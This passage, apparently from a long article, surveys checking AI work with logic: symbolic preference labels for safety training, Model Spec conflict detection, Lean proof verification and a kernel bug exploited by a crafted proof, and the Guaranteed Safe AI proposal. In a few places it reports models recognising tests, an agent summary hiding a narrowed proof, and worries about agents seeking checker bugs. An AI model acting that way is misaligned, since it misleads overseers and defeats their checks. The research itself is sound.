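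A validator of this kind would also rely on the same ontology as the prompt. If an employee entered the wrong limit for bad loans there, the model would repeat it and the validator would approve it. HAIMEDA, like the Siemens reasoner, assumes its input is correct. If the expert had typed the letter O in the notes, the checker would have accepted the same mistake in the report.

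## Auditing the rules behind safety training labels

HAIMEDA checks what a model has already written, whereas safety training changes what the model tends to write. In preference training, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. An algorithm such as direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the model to make that answer more likely relative to the other. The mark doesn't record the reason for the choice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. Annotators may choose different answers depending on whether they care most about accuracy, sending the user to a doctor or calming the user down.

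*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) presents Symbolic Preference Labeling (SPL), which records the reason for each label. A language model describes the prompt and the answers using a fixed set of attributes, and eight hand-written rules turn those attributes into a preference. SPL establishes that the rules are consistent and that the labels follow from the recorded attributes. Separate tests are needed to establish that the attributes are correct and that the trained model follows the rules.

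### OpenAI's weighted rules

OpenAI put written rules into training earlier. In OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company states that it has used them since it launched GPT-4. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe the method. A language model estimates the probability that each of about 20 propositions is true of an answer, such as "Response contains a short apology". A program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to a score for helpfulness:

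`total reward = helpfulness score + w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + ...`

To find the weights, the team wrote rules that sort answers into ideal, less good and unacceptable. They generated four example answers for each of about 6,700 prompts and fitted the weights so that better answers received higher totals.

A weighted sum lets an answer's strengths offset its faults. Suppose a judgmental tone has a weight of −2, and the model gives a 90% probability that an answer is judgmental. The answer loses 1.8 points, but it still wins if its helpfulness score is 3 points higher than its rival's. SPL's rules instead rank any answer they class as harmful last, whatever its other merits. This makes the reason for a preference easier to state, but SPL's true-or-false attributes discard the uncertainty that the weighted sum and PL-Guard keep.

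In a blind evaluation by people, OpenAI's method avoided unsafe content in 97% of answers and avoided needless refusals on 97% of harmless prompts. The corresponding figures for training on human safety labels were 100% and 85%. An earlier model trained on human labels had refused every harmless test prompt, because too few labels marked such refusals as bad. But the rules depend heavily on the model that judges the propositions. The largest model was right 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

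More recent systems use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that rubrics are ordinary text, so their ambiguities affect training.

### From attributes to a label

In SPL, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct assigns each prompt one of ten topics. It also decides whether the prompt has an educational, historical or fictional framing, and whether it asks for a specific method or for ordered steps. For each response, it decides whether the response refuses, gives useful information, includes warnings or points to help such as a crisis line. Six of the eight rules fit in a small table:

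| Prompt | Verdict on a refusal | Verdict on an informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday topic | Unjustified refusal (R1) | Helpful compliance (R6) |
| Sensitive topic with one of the three framings, but no request for a method or steps | Unjustified refusal (R2) | Helpful compliance (R7) |
| Sensitive topic with a request for a method or steps | Justified refusal (R3) | Harmful compliance (R5) |

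R8 gives the verdict "partial compliance" to any response that neither refuses nor informs. R9 justifies some refusals about self-harm that point to help. The researchers removed R4.

The verdicts have fixed ranks: helpful compliance (4), justified refusal (3), partial compliance (2), unjustified refusal (1) and harmful compliance (0). SPL labels the higher-ranked response as preferred. If the ranks are equal, or no rule applies to one of the responses, SPL leaves the pair unlabeled.

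In the first pair of the training set, the prompt asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by attorneys, based on a passage:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Everyday | Everyday |
| Historical framing | Yes | Yes |
| Other framings, method, steps | No | No |
| Refuses | No | Yes |
| Gives useful information | Yes | No |
| Includes warnings | No | Yes |
| Points to help | No | No |
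| Rule | R6 | R1 |
| Verdict and rank | Helpful compliance, 4 | Unjustified refusal, 1 |

SPL therefore prefers A. It stores the attributes, the rules applied, the verdicts and the ranking, so anyone can recompute the label without calling a language model. As with the Siemens hazards, a reader who disputes a label can find the step they disagree with. Lyu and Rahmani recomputed all 465 labels in their training set this way. They haven't tested whether the records help auditors find more errors.

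### Changing one rule

The records also show which rules produced each label:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful compliance (R6) | Unjustified refusal (R1) | 282 |
| Helpful compliance (R7) | Unjustified refusal (R2) | 91 |
| Justified refusal (R3) | Harmful compliance (R5) | 90 |
| Partial compliance (R8) | Unjustified refusal (R2) | 2 |

Suppose a developer decides that a model may refuse a student's question about a sensitive topic, and changes the verdict of R2 to "justified refusal". Only the two labels in the last row reverse, because justified refusal outranks partial compliance. The 91 labels in the second row stay the same, because helpful compliance still outranks justified refusal. The difference in rank shrinks from three to one, but its size doesn't affect the training. To teach the model to refuse these questions, the developer would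 also have to change R7 to "harmful compliance", for a total of 93 reversed labels. Someone who read only the rules could easily expect the first edit to be enough.

The table also shows that every one of the 465 pairs compares a refusal with a response that doesn't refuse, so none trains the model to prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one. The rules couldn't make that distinction either. Suppose somebody asks how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products. R5 would classify both instructions for making the gas and advice on storing the products safely as harmful compliance if Llama marked both as informative. Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge that a solver "cannot recover distinctions absent from the attributes and rules".

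### What the solver proves

The Z3 solver checked all 25 pairs of rules with different verdicts for conflicts. It found no combination of attributes to which both rules in a pair apply, so the rules can never give one response two verdicts. A solver isn't strictly necessary here, because there are only 5,120 possible combinations. The researchers also ran an ordinary program on every combination and got the same results.

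No rule applies to 476 of the combinations, some of which describe ordinary questions. For example, "Is bleach poisonous to cats?" is on a sensitive topic under SPL's definitions (chemistry and biology), but it has no explicit educational framing and doesn't request a method. SPL would produce no verdict on either a refusal or an informative answer.

Consistent rules can still produce incoherent labels. In an earlier version of SPL, Llama described the prompt separately for each response, and its two descriptions differed in 291 of 481 pairs. In the larger pool from which the researchers chose those pairs, 104 of 1,247 labels ranked an unjustified refusal above harmful compliance. Those labels imply both that the model should have answered the prompt and that answering it was harmful. The solver couldn't detect this contradiction because it checks the verdicts on one response at a time. SPL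 now describes each prompt once and reuses that description for every response, which reversed 65 of the 465 labels.

### Conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec

The documents that companies use to guide training are much longer. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) count 405 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. They argue that translating such a document into logic would lose distinctions such as that between "may" and "must". Their system, VeriSpec, keeps the rules in English and uses a language model, Claude Opus 5, to look for conflicts. To report a conflict, the model must describe a situation in which two rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict.

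VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five. In one, a user submits code that contains a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back. One rule forbids the model from changing anything the user didn't ask it to change, and another requires it to produce code that runs. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began internal discussions. Without the requirement to provide evidence, the same model reported 221 conflicts in the same groups of rules, and the reviewers confirmed three.

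One of the five confirmed conflicts is doubtful. In that case, a mother describes conduct that puts her child at risk and asks the model to say she isn't a bad mother. Under one rule, the model "may" be polite to avoid worsening worries about self-image, and another rule forbids flattery. A response that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule, because the first allows politeness but doesn't require it. A logic that separates permissions from duties would have made this clear.

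VeriSpec can find conflicts in a document that nobody has formalized, but it can't show that none remain. Z3 can rule out remaining conflicts for SPL, but only for eight rules and ten attributes. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) instead gave twelve models more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and looked for disagreement between the models. Xie and colleagues object that models may disagree because of their training, even when the document is clear.

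### Whether the attributes are correct

Like TRAC's verdicts, SPL's labels can be wrong if a language model misreads the text. Lyu and Rahmani compared Llama's descriptions of 200 prompts with the most common answer from six people:

| Attribute | Correct | Wrongly marked "yes" | Wrongly marked "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 79% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Educational framing | 78% | 36 | 1 |
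| Historical framing | 97% | 6 | 0 |
| Fictional framing | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Specific method | 94% | 9 | 2 |
| Ordered steps | 76% | 43 | 0 |

The topic score is probably too low, because the people had only four topics to choose from, and 30 of the 40 mismatches involved other topics.

These figures leave out eight prompts for which Llama offered support or crisis advice instead of filling in the attributes. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. A developer who discarded such failures would lose training data on one of the most sensitive subjects.

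The researchers also changed one attribute at a time and recomputed the labels. Llama's frequent errors about ordered steps seem to have little effect on the labels. Changing that attribute from "yes" to "no" reversed only 2 of the 109 affected labels, because nearly all of those prompts also asked for a method. Educational framing matters more, since changing it from "yes" to "no" left 61 of 292 labels without an applicable rule. In the comparison with people, more than half of Llama's "yes" answers on this attribute were wrong, so the rules may fail to cover questions more often than the labels show.

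Nobody compared the response attributes with human judgements, even though every label depends on whether a response refuses. Two other language models provide some reassurance. When the researchers used their response attributes instead, no label reversed, though 35 and 42 labels disappeared, mostly because of ties. Changing the source of the prompt attributes had a larger effect, as did asking Llama to judge the responses directly:

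| Alternative labels | Same preference | Reversed | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama describes the prompt separately for each response | 400 | 65 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air describes the prompts | 409 | 46 | 10 |
| Mistral Large describes the prompts | 396 | 40 | 29 |
| Llama acts as an LLM judge | 350 | 93 | 22 |

A reversal shows that the result depends on the choice of model, though it doesn't show which label is right. Of 2,572 other prompts, Llama labeled 1,382 as having an educational framing, GLM 771 and Mistral 276. The six people also agreed least about this attribute, so its definition may need more improvement than the models.

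### What the trained model does

Lyu and Rahmani used the labels to train Gemma-4-12B-it, a model from Google, and repeated the training five times. They then gave it 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 655 toxic prompts. A program counted refusals by searching the start of each response for phrases such as "I can't help". The judge had no preference on 22 pairs, so the researchers made that comparison on the other 443:

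| Training labels | Pairs | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| SPL | 465 | 40.8% | 85.0% |
| SPL's earlier version | 465 | 43.8% | 84.7% |
| SPL | 443 | 40.5% | 85.0% |
| SPL's earlier version | 443 | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| LLM judge | 443 | 45.6% | 84.8% |

After training on the 465 SPL labels, the model refused about 58 fewer harmless prompts and about 7 fewer toxic ones. The count doesn't measure whether its answers to the toxic prompts were dangerous. On the 443 pairs, SPL's labels led to fewer needless refusals than the judge's labels, with no clear difference on toxic prompts. But SPL selected all of the pairs, so the result doesn't show that rules generally make better labels than a judge.

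The result is also hard to explain. The model trained on the judge's labels refused more harmless prompts, although those labels favored compliance more often. The judge preferred a response that it classed as helpful compliance in 430 of the 443 pairs, while SPL did so in 357.

Earlier studies show that preference training can have effects its labels don't suggest. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that DPO rarely changed which of two training answers a model was more likely to give. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), DPO lowered one model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 74% to 33%. In most of the training pairs, both answers were refusals, and training made both less likely.

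Refusal rates alone can't show that the trained model follows SPL's rules. A more direct test would apply the rules to the model's new responses, although errors in the attributes would affect that test too. OpenAI tests compliance with its Model Spec by having a language model grade responses to 596 prompts. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations occur.

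*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested models in longer conversations designed to make them break their developers' rules. The violation rate for Anthropic's rules fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. The results don't show whether the improvement came from training on the written rules, from better training in general, or from models recognising that they were being tested.

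## AI mathematics checked in Lean

Mathematics is the subject best suited to checking a language model's work with logic. Its terms have exact definitions, unlike phrases such as "educational framing" or "reasonably certain", and its theorems don't depend on how machines behave in the physical world. Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, can check every step of a proof. But someone still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean matches the one in the paper, and this has become harder since AI systems began writing Lean proofs millions of lines long.

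### Statement, proof and kernel

These two lines of Lean state and prove that a² + b² is at least 2ab for all real numbers a and b:

`theorem two_squares (a b : ℝ) : a^2 + b^2 ≥ 2*a*b := by`
`nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]`

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and the second line is the proof. The proof supplies one fact, that (a − b)² is never negative, and a search procedure called `nlinarith` does the remaining algebra. Neither this procedure nor a language model that writes a proof has to be reliable, because Lean passes whatever they produce to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic.

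An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then accepts the theorem but issues a warning, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor (2026) explain in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. Authors can also add to Lean's three standard axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false or contradictory additions undermine any proof that uses them. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on and, according to *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, also reveals any `sorry`.

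Lean's logic is about as safe as ordinary mathematics. Earlier work showed that it is consistent exactly if standard set theory plus an assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that the two systems also agree on every statement in second-order arithmetic, which covers a large part of mathematics.

### A true theorem about a number that doesn't exist

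A proof can pass all these checks and still mislead. The following example is a simplified version of one in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026):

`def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}`
`def r : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)`
`theorem square : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring`

The first line is meant to define n₀ as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every n equals n + 0. In a textbook, this mistake would make a theorem about r meaningless. But Lean's `sInf`, which finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 when the set is empty. So n₀ is 0, r is 1, and the theorem reduces to 4 = 4.

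The kernel correctly accepts this proof, and the list of axioms contains nothing unusual. But the definition changes the meaning of "the smallest number such that", and only a reader who knows how `sInf` treats empty sets would notice.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Until recently, people had to write nearly all formal proofs by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days.

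The following month OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. It soon withdrew three over a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that Lean prevents such errors, because more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code and the three withdrawals seem to share one cause.

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the project's blog, sets out four questions to ask before trusting such code:

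| Question | Example of a failure | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | The code proves only a special case | A reader who knows both Lean and the mathematics |
| Does the code compile? | It needs a different version of Lean | A computer, sometimes a very large one |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | The proof contains `sorry` or an extra axiom | A program that inspects the proof |
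| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? | The kernel accepts a proof of something false | Independently written checkers |

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement still compiles, but because it is false, no proof of it would compile.

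A Lean statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because it can be proved. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. Manuscript 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that result impressive, but the full conjecture still depends on the written argument. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It published the code to accompany the papers, and Buzzard suspects that some of the formalizations were unfinished.

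The figure of 290 doesn't quite match the earlier one, since 45% of 722 is about 325. One is a number of papers and the other a number of theorems, so they could differ if some papers share a theorem. With either total, the code omits the main theorem in roughly one case in eight.

Comparing statements is sometimes a large job. Experts have reviewed the nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, but it lacks many concepts that current research needs. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. To understand its statement, a reader must read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena Project post calls the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that these definitions are right. The proof is evidence against some errors, because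 if a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But if a definition were too broad, the list would include more than it should, and the theorem would be weaker but still true.

Mathematicians can learn to spot such errors without learning to write proofs in Lean. Liehr and colleagues practised by having a language model write a theorem in Lean twice, once correctly and once with a subtle mistake, and then trying to identify the one with the mistake.

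The other questions are easier to answer by computer, although Buzzard's machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem. He told the company he could make no claims about the code until he saw it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

For the third question, the Lean developers recommend a tool called comparator, which checks whether the submitted code proves exactly the statement in a trusted copy, using only permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises using it whenever a proof might be "malicious", a category that includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run all four tests on OpenAI's release, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

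### The kernel bug of July 2026

The fourth question became practical in the summer of 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement from which every other statement follows.

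The Lean team pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the cause in a postmortem dated 1 August, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean lets users define their own types of data, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles nested definitions like this by building a simpler auxiliary version. If the definition had a parameter that none of its parts used, the auxiliary version left it out, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it.

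Nobody could have triggered this bug in Lean's kernel by accident in an ordinary proof. Lean normally checks a definition before the kernel receives it, so an attacker had to write a program that sent the definition to the kernel directly. The bug was in the kernel's code and did not affect Lean's logic.

However, comparator didn't stop the false proof, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The main defence against kernel bugs is to run the proof through a second checker written by somebody else. One such checker, nanoda, did check the spot that the kernel missed, but Kumar's file got past a week-old version of it by exploiting an unrelated bug that the developers had just fixed. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work, since the false proof needed a different bug in each program, but that users must keep both programs up to date. A third checker,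 lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had ported that part of the code from the kernel. A second check adds little where it can repeat the first one's mistakes, as with Amazon's three translations of each chatbot answer.

AI seems to have made such bugs easier to find. Six days before the fix, the Lean team had repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). Comparator did protect users against that one. Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* that some people began to worry that AI agents would look for kernel bugs instead of proving theorems, but that he has not yet seen an agent do so without being asked.

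Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of `False`. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, users of Lean 4.36.0 can run the official kernel and four other checkers with one command.

Using more checkers doesn't help with the first of Buzzard's questions, because they all check the same Lean statement. Artificial Wasteland, a website written by a language model, audited 26 of its own Lean files using the four questions. Six checkers accepted every file, but the audit found thirteen places where the site's text overstated what the files proved.

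### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time (blow-up). On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can when a suitable force acts on the fluid, and published a paper and Lean code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) have little doubt that the solution is correct, "even though the natural-language proof is mostly incomprehensible".

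Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. But they argue that it doesn't show the written proof is correct, because an AI told to turn a written proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts any proof of the theorem. If a step in the text is wrong or awkward to formalize, the AI can replace it.

They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a deliberately wrong proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the fact that the code compiled did not confirm the original argument.

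In OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, they found two steps where the paper and the code differ:

| Step | Written paper | Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 8.6: what must be known about a function F to control m derivatives of the solution to an equation involving F | m + 4 derivatives of F | m + 5 derivatives of F |
| A bound on a pressure term, used to prove that two solutions are the same | Depends on the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities | Also depends on how quickly that difference changes in space |

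In the first row, the paper claims more than the Lean code proves, but its argument supports the claim. The argument breaks F into waves and adds up their contributions. If F has m + 4 well-behaved derivatives, a wave of frequency k contributes at most about k^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives multiplies this by k^m, and solving the equation multiplies it by at most about k, which leaves k^−3. In two dimensions, such a sum is finite for any exponent below −2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean code proves its version using an auxiliary result that requires a fifth.

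The second difference is harder to assess. The code splits the pressure term differently and uses other inequalities, and neither bound simply implies the other. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. They examined only these two steps closely, in a paper of more than 120 pages, so their examples don't show how much of the text the code follows.

A mathematician who only needs to know that blow-up can occur can rely on the Lean theorem, but one who uses the paper's stronger bound from Lemma 8.6 has to check the written argument, because Lean never checked that bound. Avigad and colleagues report that many of the papers in OpenAI's larger release also differ from their Lean versions "in subtle or significant ways", so the same caution applies there.

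Translating a whole text faithfully into Lean, with every definition and lemma, is much harder than finding some proof of one theorem. In May 2026 researchers at Meta announced that they had formalized large parts of 26 textbooks, with 45,000 verified statements and definitions. They reported in their paper that they had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked through that book's code and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta's team had tested whether the translations were faithful, but other AI systems did most of the testing.

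### A limit on perfect translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translation, which they summarise as follows: faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem". The proof builds on the example with `sInf`. Suppose a textbook chooses a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n₀ as the smallest natural number n for which

`p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0`

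has no solution in natural numbers. It then states something trivial about n₀. If n₀ exists, a translator can put the statement into Lean. If it doesn't, the statement is about nothing, and a faithful translator must decline.

No algorithm can make this decision correctly for every polynomial, even with access to a device that solves the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it. The researchers then construct definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there exists", and each layer makes the decision harder, without limit.

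The theorem applies to a translator that must handle every possible text, always give an answer and never be wrong. It doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", or to one that cannot use n₀ until somebody has proved in Lean that the number exists. The second translator would reject some legitimate texts but never accept this kind of empty definition, so it would be sound but incomplete.

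Mathematicians face the same limit and usually deal with it by proving that an object exists before using it. Turing's result likewise doesn't stop engineers from proving that a particular program will finish. The theorem also doesn't show how often AI systems mistranslate real papers. Neither of the differences in the Navier–Stokes proof arose from an undecidable definition.

### KAPPA and the errors in published proofs

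If the aim is to check the written argument, the AI has to be prevented from replacing it. She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, describe a set of Claude agents that do this for papers in statistics. For each numbered result, one agent writes the statement in Lean and lists the steps of the paper's proof. A second agent compares this draft with the paper before anyone tries to prove it, and a program records a fingerprint of the statement so that nobody can change it unnoticed. A third agent must then prove each step in the paper's order. If the paper doesn't justify a step, the agent leaves a gap and reports it. Each result gets one of four verdicts:

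- **Verified unconditionally.** Lean has checked the paper's own proof.
- **Verified conditionally.** The proof relies on inputs that Lean hasn't checked, such as a theorem from another paper, and the report lists them.
- **Issue recorded.** The statement or its proof has a problem, which a second agent has confirmed.
- **Unfinished.** The agents reached no conclusion, for example because Mathlib lacks a concept.

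KAPPA checked the two lemmas in a demonstration paper. It verified that a² + b² ≥ 2ab and refuted the claim that x² ≥ x for every real number x, giving the counterexample x = 1/2.

She and Wang then chose three published papers whose authors had later corrected an error, and gave KAPPA the uncorrected versions. The agents had no network access, so they couldn't open the corrections.

| Subject of the paper | Published error | Results checked | Time | Cost |
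|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing forecasts | A proposition is false | 5 | 130 minutes | $36 |
| Heavy-tailed distributions | The proof of a true theorem has a wrong step | 12 | 171 minutes | $65 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method | A proof doesn't cover every case it claims to | 6 | 154 minutes | $36 |

KAPPA found all three errors at the steps identified in the corrections. In the first paper, an average was supposed to be at most 1, and KAPPA constructed a case with a single coin toss in which it is 5/4. In the third, a proof was meant to hold whenever a parameter β is greater than 2. KAPPA proved in Lean that one of the proof's conditions fails when β is between 2 and about 2.585, the same range as in the correction.

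It also reported nine problems that the corrections don't mention. She and Wang checked all nine by hand and confirmed that they are real. Most are missing conditions for unusual cases, such as a random variable that is always zero, but two of the theorems are false as printed.

The researchers also gave the papers to Claude Opus 5.5 on its own, once as an agent that could run Lean and once as a chatbot without tools:

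| | KAPPA | Agent with Lean | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results classified correctly (of 23) | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Verdicts backed by a complete Lean proof of the paper's statement | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Verdicts with a hidden assumption, a narrowed statement or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

The chatbot also found all three published errors, and it classified nearly as many results correctly as KAPPA did. As with Amazon's tool and the LLM judges, the formal system's clearer advantage is the evidence it leaves. The agent with Lean reported one theorem as proved when its code covered only the case p < q, and its summary didn't mention the restriction, so a reader could have discovered it only by going through the code. With KAPPA, anyone can rerun the Lean proofs without a language model, and its report prints the statements of the main results alongside where they appear in the paper.

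Claude may have seen the first two corrections in training, since they appeared before its training data ends in June 2026. The third appeared in September, so memory can't explain that result. But She and Wang knew of that correction when they chose which parts of the long paper to check, which made the test easier. They tested 42 results, including 19 from papers they had written as examples, and consider this too few to estimate error rates.

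KAPPA also relies on language models to compare the paper with the Lean statement. In the second paper, an agent's first draft of one result made a false assumption from which any conclusion would follow. The reviewing agent noticed the error and rejected the draft. If it had missed the error, the kernel would have accepted the proof, so She and Wang advise authors to read the Lean statements of their main results themselves.

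## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Unlike a theorem about whole numbers, a proof that an AI system won't hurt anyone depends on facts about the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing the relevant facts down in mathematics and proving that the system stays safe as long as they hold. It is a position paper by 17 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the applications it describes are mostly plans.

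They argue that testing alone can't give strong assurance, because testers may miss failures that users later find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system that recognises tests could also behave well only while somebody is testing it. A guaranteed safe system instead has three parts besides the AI itself:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
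- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Cedar can guarantee that John's agent never gets a $650 refund approved, and it needs no world model to do so because the amount is in the tool call. Proving that a robot won't injure anybody does require a world model, because injuries depend on what happens after the robot's command.

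### A proof about a water tank

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a building's water tank and tries to save electricity. The specification is that the tank must always hold between 20 and 100 litres. In the world model, each minute the pump adds exactly what the controller orders, from 0 to 10 litres, and people use anything from 2 to 8 litres.

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as a monitor checks its orders. Before each order is carried out, the monitor calculates the lowest and highest levels that could result. If either is outside the limits, a simple backup controller takes over. It pumps 8 litres if the tank holds 60 or less, and 2 litres otherwise. For example, if the tank holds 22 litres and the AI orders 3 more, the level could fall to 17. The monitor rejects the order, the backup pumps 8 litres, and the tank holds between 22 and 28 litres at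 the end of the minute.

The proof shows that a level within the limits is always followed by another. This is true of any order the monitor accepts. When the backup pumps 8 litres, the level can't fall, and it rises to at most 66. When the backup pumps 2, the level can't rise, and it stays above 54. The theorem is therefore:

*For every starting level from 20 to 100 litres, every sequence of orders from the AI, and every pattern of use from 2 to 8 litres a minute, the tank holds between 20 and 100 litres at the end of every minute.*

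This holds even if the AI tries to empty the tank, as long as it can affect the tank only through the pump. If it could also persuade a caretaker to open the drain, the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem also doesn't cover the time between measurements. If the tank held 20 litres and people drew 8 in the first few seconds, the level would drop to 12 before the pump caught up.

### How strong each part can be

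Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
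| Verifier | 0: no measurable guarantee | 4: a program that automatically searches for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal counts a verifier as strong only from level 8, where a test program can at least calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. At level 6, the program would cover every input if it ran forever, but a user learns little from running it for a week.

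The tank's specification is at level 3 and its verifier at level 10. Its world model would reach level 3 once engineers had audited it. Some systems from earlier sections also fit on the specification scale. An LLM judge that applies a policy written in English is at level 2. Cedar's refund rule is at level 3, and PL-Guard, which applies logical rules to facts that a neural network has judged, is at level 4. Those systems have little or no world model, the part that makes this proposal so ambitious.

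### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, took the idea to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million for the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

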